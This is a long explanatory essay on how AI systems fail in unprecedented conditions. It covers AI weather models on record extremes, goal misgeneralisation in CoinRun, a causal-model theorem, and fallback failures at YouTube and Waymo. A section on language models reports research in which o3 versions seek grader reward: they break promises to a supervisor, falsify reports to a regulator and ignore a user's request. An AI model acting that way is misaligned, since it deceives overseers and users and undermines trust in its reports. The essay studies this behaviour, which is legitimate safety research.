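Even the version trained on the full data did not reproduce the physical balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre, so its better forecasts came from examples of strong storms rather than from having learned that law. FourCastNet is an early model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it takes little compute to train, and they tested only one kind of extreme weather.

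### Dubai's rainstorm

On 16 April 2024, 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai Airport, about as much as it usually gets in a year and a half, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall averaged over a square 100 km wide reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. Yet Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both predicted over 50 mm five days ahead. Critics of the pessimistic view of AI in unprecedented conditions often cite this success.

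In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more, but none near Dubai. To test this explanation, they capped the rainfall in those storms at 30 mm per 12 hours and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, but it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

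This is good evidence that rain in other regions affects the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data withheld strong examples and also trained the model to predict little rain from powerful storms. Training from scratch without those storms would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm well, so the case doesn't show an advantage for AI.

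Another withholding experiment had a more hopeful result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), researchers removed 96 of the longest and most intense storms, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data of a model called StormGen. The model then generated 32 versions of each missing storm from its initial rainfall, and many reached into the excluded range. However, the researchers had set the model to produce extreme storms, so the experiment didn't show whether it could forecast when to expect one.

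### Heat, cold and wind records in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on records from around the world. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Values in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events.

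The study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models predicted wind more accurately at nearly all lead times. But HRES predicted record heat, cold and wind more accurately than all three at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in short-range forecasts. The results were similar for records from 2018.

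The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if limited by a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew much less than the AI models' errors for heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations have no special boundary at the old record.

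### The forecaster's dilemma

A forecaster who predicts record heat every day will score very well if we count only the days when a record was broken, because that leaves out the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The dilemma is a particular problem for AI models trained to minimise squared error, since the best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes.

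Suppose the best available information gives a bell curve of possible temperatures for tomorrow, centred on 38°C with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38°C. If we select only days on which the temperature $Y$ ends up above some threshold $u$, the average gap between outcome and forecast is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y - 38 \mid Y > u] = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{u-38}{\sigma}$$

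where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of $a$.

| Days we select | Average temperature on those days | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 38.0°C | 0.0°C |
| Above 40°C | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 44.6°C | 6.6°C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly even when the forecast of the average is the best possible. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form. The pattern that looked like a soft cap is therefore weak evidence that one exists. HRES largely avoids the problem because it simulates one possible future, which can be as extreme as the real one.

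This objection applies much less to the FourCastNet experiment, which compared versions of the same model trained in the same way. The version with full data was just as good on weaker storms, so its success on strong ones didn't come from exaggerating every storm.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and made several checks. They reported errors on all days. They drew precision–recall curves, which penalize false alarms by comparing the share of predicted records that occurred with the share of actual records that a model predicted. Finally, they compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on only the cases where both had forecast a record. HRES remained ahead in both checks on records.

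Zhang has since co-written a paper that limits this conclusion, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It scored HRES and three AI models on records in 2022. The four models' miss and false-alarm rates imply the following numbers for every 100 heat records that occurred.

| Model | Records predicted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 99 |
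| GraphCast | 30 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile for a city that would lose more than about three times as much from a missed record as from a needless warning. On a score that includes false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than the AI models at longer lead times. But that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it isn't neutral either. Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration and found that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, with slightly less in Pangu-Weather's.

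This doesn't explain why HRES also had better precision–recall curves in the earlier study, which used different years. The choice of reference data may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues had mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored two-day-ahead forecasts for 2020 against each reference separately. On heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors when ERA5 was the reference, and HRES had smaller errors when the operational estimate was. On wind records that occurred, HRES did better with either reference. The evidence that physics-based models predict the intensity of records better is therefore strongest for wind.

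### Newer models that predict a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts, so they don't have to average the extremes away. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022.

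Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2's ensemble average was also closer to the actual temperature on those days. Three days ahead, its probabilities for a record had a Brier score 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, so many of these misses came from a bias that forecasters can remove, but the AI models still gave better probabilities.

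The researchers repeated the test with readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models stayed ahead by a smaller margin, and about half of the station records were still hotter than anything in WeatherNext 2's ensemble. Results against ERA5 were mixed. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational estimate often differ on where records occurred. For 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records and the operational estimate about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both.

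Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles further beyond the old records, measuring each margin in local standard deviations of the monthly extremes. In two-day forecasts of heat, the AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Much of that gain came from days without such extreme heat, because the physics-based ensemble predicted heat that far beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred. The gain is therefore weak evidence against a soft cap. On the few occasions when such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones.

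For cold, by contrast, WeatherNext 2's error on the deepest records, counting only the part of the forecast beyond that threshold, was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (0.38°C against 0.74°C). For wind, all but one of the AI models lost some or all of their advantage on deeper records at longer lead times. The evidence on whether the newer models can predict the intensity of a record is therefore mixed, and the heat result at two standard deviations depends on only 28 observations.

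Hurricane forecasts show a similar division between location and strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's position in about 90% of them, and it was better at predicting where in a storm the strongest winds would be. But it tended to underestimate their strength at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

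Accurate track forecasts help people plan evacuations, but they are weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar conditions, because large-scale winds steer cyclones and those winds are not rare. Even the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on the full data.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 papers and concluded that physics-based models still outperform data-driven ones on record-breaking weather. Only a handful of the papers dealt with records explicitly, and almost all of those tested models that give a single forecast, so the review provides little evidence about ensembles. It found more consistent gains from combining the two approaches. For example, for the floods in northern China in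 July 2023, researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecast of the surrounding weather to drive a detailed physics-based model of the region. This extended useful forecasts of the heaviest rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5.

### From weather to economic and social upheaval

Some of these findings should apply beyond weather. Two economic models with the same average error could differ as much in a crisis as the versions of FourCastNet did on Category 5 storms. The forecaster's dilemma also applies to economics. After a financial crash, the analysts who predicted it get attention, even those who had predicted one every year. A fair comparison would also count the predicted crashes that didn't happen.

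The result on transfer is also relevant to general models. In early 2020, data from the first countries to close their shops might have helped a model forecast sales in countries that closed theirs later. Data from a banking crisis might have helped very little, even if sales had fallen as far, because people stop buying for different reasons when they lose their savings than when shops are shut. Meteorologists can say which storms are alike because they understand what drives each type, but economists have a harder time judging which past crises resemble one that has just begun.

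The advantage of built-in laws is much harder to reproduce. Economic models include some rules that always hold, such as that one person's spending is another's income, and epidemic models include the rule that infection needs contact. But these rules don't determine how many people will stay at home after a frightening news report. Modellers have to estimate that from past behaviour, and people may now behave differently. A retailer in March 2020 therefore had no equivalent of HRES, and the traditional statistical models it could have used instead were fitted to the same outdated data.

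Physical laws also help AI developers prepare for events that haven't happened. Zhang and colleagues suggest using physics-based simulations to produce extremes stronger than any on record and adding them to the training data. Carriero and colleagues trained their economic model on artificial series for a similar purpose, but economists have no equivalent laws for confirming that a simulated crisis is realistic. A forecast of record heat also doesn't change the temperature, so weather forecasters don't have to account for shifts caused by their own predictions.

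Most weather records are also broken by small margins. Of the 5,129 heat records that Van Velthoven and colleagues counted in ERA5 for 2022, only 28 beat the previous record by more than two local standard deviations. By contrast, when New Zealand's GDP growth was forecast by repeating earlier values, the typical error grew about 16-fold during the pandemic.

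## Systems that stay capable but pursue the wrong aim

The weather models and demand forecasters of 2020 failed by making wrong predictions, and temperature readings or empty shelves soon showed the errors. A system that takes actions can also fail by competently pursuing an aim its developers did not intend.

Suppose a hospital trains an agent to schedule planned operations and rewards it when patients get the care they need. In ordinary years, beds are usually full when this happens, so the agent may learn to keep the beds full instead. In March 2020, hospitals needed empty beds for COVID-19 patients. An agent that had lost its competence would have double-booked surgeons, and staff would have switched it off. A competent agent with the wrong aim would have filled every cancelled slot with a new patient and kept the beds full. Its timetables would have looked excellent. As with any silent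 shift, staff could have detected the problem only from data on whether patients were getting the care they needed.

Hardly any of the recorded failures of 2020 were of this kind, because most of the models only made predictions. Ocado's security software is a borderline case. It correctly detected unusual traffic but wrongly treated the customers as attackers, which we could call either a wrong prediction or the competent pursuit of a wrong aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that these two kinds of failure are hard to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples. They are easier to separate in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Capability there roughly means knowing how the environment works, and the aim corresponds to a reward function.

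### A coin that moved

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally. In this kind of failure, a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an aim other than the one its training was meant to instil. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

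The reward function was correct, since it paid only for the coin. But on the training levels, running right earned exactly as much as seeking the coin. If $R$ is the intended reward and $R'$ is a reward for reaching the right-hand end, then for an agent that runs right,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[R] = \mathbb{E}_P[R'], \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[R] < \mathbb{E}_Q[R']$$

where $P$ stands for the training levels and $Q$ for the test levels. This differs from a badly written reward, on which a system can score highly while doing something its developers dislike. The CoinRun agent scored badly on the very reward that had trained it.

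Even so, someone could have mistaken the agent's score for partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a run to the right often passes through the coin by accident. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and the paper suggests that its small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava.

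More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test, and more randomisation increased that likelihood further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

A rough calculation shows how little the training score changes in the 2% case. If an agent that runs right gets a moved coin 55.5% of the time, and always gets the others, its success rate in training is

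$$0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.555 \approx 99.1\%$$

compared with 100% for a perfect coin-seeker. A developer might dismiss a gap of 0.9 points as noise, but levels that create such a gap were enough to change what the agent pursued.

Other games needed more variety. In a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

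The game closest to the pandemic involved keys and chests, and only their proportions changed between training and the test. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and keys outnumbered chests two to one in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

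### Telling the two failures apart

Langosco and colleagues also propose a statistical test for separating lost competence from a wrong aim. It asks whether a path $\tau$ through the environment is more probable if some goal produced it or if an arbitrary fixed policy did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and the second over possible policies $d$, and $\eta$ is the prior probability of each. In a small grid world, a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had only a 7% probability of being goal-directed. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old location scored 99.99%, as did one that went to the correct location. The test therefore detects lost competence, but detecting a wrong aim also requires knowing the intended goal.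 The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Looking inside the agent may not reveal its aim either. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic gave its highest estimates just beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so anyone who inferred the agent's aim from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

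### How far the games carry

One result from these games follows from logic alone, so it applies to any trained system. Training can't distinguish between two aims that earn the same reward on every training case. So a high score doesn't establish that a system has the intended aim, even if the reward function is correct.

The games are a poor guide to which aim a system will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but another kind of network might have favoured shape over colour. We also can't infer from the 2% figure in CoinRun how much variety a hospital's scheduling agent would need in training.

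The game agents also had much less information than a modern language model. They had the pixels on the screen and a score, and nobody could tell them in words to get the coin. Their failure rates therefore don't apply to a system that has read about hospitals and can follow a written instruction. One might hope that a system that understood its environment well enough would not make such mistakes.

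### A theorem about understanding

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent needs a certain kind of understanding to cope with many shifts. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can predict the effects of changing one of them. The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision to maximise a utility $U$. Under a shift $\sigma$, its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy $\pi^*_\sigma$:

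$$\delta_\sigma = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]$$

Suppose the regret is at most $\delta$ for every shift in a large set $\Sigma$. Then it is possible to recover an approximate causal model from the agent's policies alone, with probabilities $P'$ that satisfy

$$\left|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\right| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are the direct causes of the variable $v_i$. The error limit $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for an agent with no regret and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

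The proof searches for shifts at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose demand in a shop is either normal or high, and an agent decides whether to order extra stock. Its utility is 1 if the order matches demand and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher tells the agent that some event will force demand to be high with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leave it alone. If the usual chance of high demand is $p$, the new chance is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)p$, and the best decision changes when this reaches one half. An agent with no regret that starts ordering extra stock at $\lambda = 0.375$ has revealed that

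$$p = \frac{0.5 - 0.375}{1 - 0.375} = 0.2$$

The researcher could learn how rain affects demand by repeating the search for days when rain is certain. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch at any chance of high demand between 45% and 55%. The researcher can then infer from the same observation only that $p$ lies between 0.12 and 0.28.

The theorem has demanding conditions. $\Sigma$ must include all "local" shifts, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and random mixtures of these shifts. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment, which rules out self-caused shifts and games like CoinRun. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this last condition, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for tasks with several steps. The result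 holds for almost all environments, except some that are finely tuned. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the agent's task easier, so the theorem also applies to agents that succeed without being told.

The theorem also assumes that the utility function is known and fixed, so it can't ensure that a system pursues the intended aim. A second agent in the shop whose utility is 1 when the order does *not* match demand would need the same estimate of $p$, and its decision would change at the same value of $\lambda$, but in the opposite direction. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. *General agents contain world models* likewise derives the world model from an agent's policy and a given goal. Success under many shifts is therefore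 good evidence that a system understands its environment, but the same understanding would serve a harmful aim equally well.

The theorem also gives a reason to worry about competence, because no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts if the training data can't reveal the causal structure. Sales records from before 2020 could hardly have shown how a lockdown affects demand, however well someone analysed them.

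### Language models and their graders

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automatic grader scores, for example by running tests on the model's code. Satisfying the grader resembles reaching the right-hand end in CoinRun, because whenever the grader scores a task correctly, a model that aims for a high grade behaves the same as one that aims to do what people want.

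Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. They set the grader against another authority because a model might otherwise infer that users share the grader's preferences, and follow those preferences for the users' sake.

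The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could only finish its coding task by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
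|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw the documents. It became honest when it learned that honesty would earn reward, even though the same documents described a leadership that preferred completion. A developer who saw only the 9% figure would have called the model honest. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

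The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less. But on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was small and the evidence for it was mixed.

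The study's results call for caution because it covers a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and released models also go through safety training. To check the method, the researchers trained a model to favour users, but it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets. They think that model had not learned its role well. If the method is biased towards the grader, comparisons between early and late versions are more reliable than any single figure, because a constant bias would largely cancel out.

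A first attempt at replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), found no effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. This is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking, but it is weaker evidence against the finding for o3, because the models and their training differ. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect an unsuitable set-up.

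### When more variety doesn't help

In CoinRun, varied training worked because it included levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end. Adding new kinds of task to a language model's training won't separate aiming for a high score from aiming for what the developers intended if the grader scores every new task correctly.

More variety might even strengthen reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments. Suppose there are 1,000 training tasks of 10 kinds. Training can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind about 100 times, but it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader checks on all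 1,000 tasks. With 100 kinds, it can reinforce the trick only about 10 times, but the habit still 1,000 times. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, leads to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

A trait can also spread without causing any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average frequency is

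$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ records whether an answer has the trait and $w$ is its reward. Suppose half of a model's answers sound very confident, and these earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so selecting answers in proportion to reward raises the confident share from 50% to 60%, even if the grader never considers tone. In the paper's simulation, a trait that the reward ignored became more common when it accompanied good actions and rarer when it accompanied bad ones. The run to the right in CoinRun spread for the same reason, and selection among simulated news recommenders likewise favoured those that changed their readers.

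Varied training environments should favour doing what the user asked as well as seeking reward, because both habits work across environments. The outcome may depend on the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly scores 2% of tasks, a reward-seeking model can score up to two points higher than one that does what people want. In CoinRun, an advantage of about one point for the intended behaviour was enough to make agents pursue the coin. There is no reason to expect the same numbers for language models, but the comparison suggests that making graders more accurate could matter more than adding new kinds of task.

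### Judgment where instructions run out

The most hopeful view is that language models can work out what people want. If the hospital had told a language model in January 2020 to keep its beds full, the model might have inferred that the aim was to treat patients, and given the news in March, it could have suggested leaving beds empty. The agent in the yellow-line maze had no way to discover whether its trainers cared about colour or shape, but a language model could ask. On this view, broad knowledge helps most in unprecedented conditions, which the people who wrote the instructions could not have foreseen.

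OpenAI relies on something like this. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI made a major revision to it in October 2026, and the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Instructions are normally the clearest evidence of what people value, but OpenAI reasons that more capable models also need judgment for situations the instructions don't cover. The company sets firm limits on that judgment and keeps it subject to human oversight. Commenting on an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi agreed that language models are good at doing what people mean, and that this helps, but doubted that it solves the underlying problem.

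The o3 experiments offer a partial test of how a model acts when it apparently understands what people want. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, so it made a commitment and broke it. In another, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. The transcripts show that a model can infer an intention correctly and still act against it, but not how common such reasoning is, because Højmark and colleagues picked them as striking examples.

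A defender of OpenAI's approach could reply that these versions had no safety training, the stage meant to make a model act on what it understands. This is a fair objection that the study can't rule out. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training might only teach a reward-seeking model what graders reward in certain settings. They cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

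Researchers could test judgment directly by collecting instructions that people wrote before a surprising event, one that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, and asking the writers what they would have wanted. They would then give the model the old instructions and the news, and compare its actions with the writers' answers. They could also test whether good judgment depends on the grader by training one copy of the model to believe that graders reward literal obedience and another to believe that graders reward serving the writer's purpose. If both copies left the hospital beds empty, their judgment would not depend on what they believed about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable. When Højmark and colleagues tried that, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward it for doing so.

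## When the fallback fails at the same time

Many organisations got through the spring of 2020 because somebody could take over from a model that had gone wrong. At Ocado, for example, managers stopped the security software from locking out shoppers. The person, rule or simpler system that takes over is the model's fallback. Developers who admit that a model may fail in new conditions often cite its fallback as the reason to deploy the model anyway.

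Organisations usually base the size of a fallback on ordinary days. That works if requests for help arrive independently, and so rarely all at once, and if the events that cause the requests don't affect the helpers. A widespread emergency can break both conditions. When the Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, the nurses who had to manage without them were already overworked.

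### YouTube without its moderators

YouTube's software flags videos that may break the site's rules, and human reviewers normally check them. The reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). In March 2020 the company sent many reviewers home and let the software remove some videos by itself. In its announcement, YouTube warned that the software might remove some innocent videos and that appeals would take longer, because people review appeals too.

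Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the figures from YouTube's enforcement reports, and the two percentages are calculated from them.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
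| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The rise in removals doesn't by itself show that the software made more mistakes, because people may have uploaded more videos during lockdown. The success rate of appeals is better evidence. It doubled, while owners appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters. The true share of mistaken removals was probably well above 1.4%, since owners appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Many had little reason to appeal, because three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, as MyJoyOnline (2020) reports, and YouTube had mostly stopped penalising channels for removals that no person had reviewed.

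All of this could have happened without the software getting worse. Without enough reviewers, each company had to choose between wrongly removing more content and leaving more harmful content up. YouTube chose to use its software more aggressively, and for violent extremism and child safety it knowingly accepted lower accuracy. Removals in those areas more than tripled. Facebook made the opposite choice when it sent moderators home. Tubefilter reports that Facebook's removals of suicide-related content fell by 79% and its removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half.

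Tubefilter (2020) reported in September that YouTube was bringing reviewers back. YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". The reviewers' decisions also train the software and help check it. With fewer reviewers, YouTube had therefore lost both part of its fallback and part of the data that would have revealed a silent shift.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

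On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for an answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution in its early days.

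According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), the first signals failed around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. By 11 p.m. its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. Not all of these involved dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

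The other stops still did harm. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. The line for reporting stuck cars was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

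Unlike YouTube's reviewers, Waymo's remote assistants were still at work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 of them, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, are on duty at any time for a worldwide fleet of 3,000 cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected failing mobile networks had cut the cars off from the assistants. Waymo instead blames the number of requests.

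### How the queue grows

Suppose a fleet of cars crosses 400 intersections a minute, and one in ten cars that meet a dark signal asks remote staff for help. The staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, one crossing in a hundred is at a dark signal, which produces 0.4 requests a minute and keeps the staff busy 2% of the time. A manager who studied a year of such days could conclude that the company employs fifty times as many remote staff as it needs.

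If every signal goes dark, 40 requests arrive each minute. Let $\lambda$ be the number of requests that arrive per minute and $\mu$ the number that staff can answer. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$, the number waiting after $t$ minutes and the wait facing a new request are

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t, \qquad W(t) = \frac{B(t)}{\mu}$$

After 15 minutes, $(40-20)\times 15 = 300$ requests are waiting, and a new one will wait $300/20 = 15$ minutes.

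| Share of crossings at dark signals | Requests per minute | Requests waiting after 15 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | almost none | almost none |
| 25% | 10 | almost none | almost none |
| 60% | 24 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 100% | 40 | 300 | 15 minutes |

The staff can keep up until half the crossings are at dark signals. Beyond that, the queue of requests grows until the power returns. This would explain how Waymo's service could run smoothly in the afternoon and so badly in the evening, although the company didn't report in its filing how many requests arrived.

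The formula doesn't account for what happens while a car waits. The car sends no further requests, which limits the queue, but it also blocks the road and can get other cars into trouble. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so assistants might have to free the cars in a particular order. Smith also suspects that robotaxi companies have poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

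### Critics and the fix

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because the cars could cross dark junctions, and a road test would have shown that they could. But the software also determined when the cars sent requests for help and whether they waited for it in a traffic lane.

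Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. But the fleet had grown. In the example, a fleet with a tenth as many cars and the same staff would send only 4 requests a minute in a complete blackout. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Cummings both support requiring additional permits for robotaxi companies once their fleets pass a certain size.

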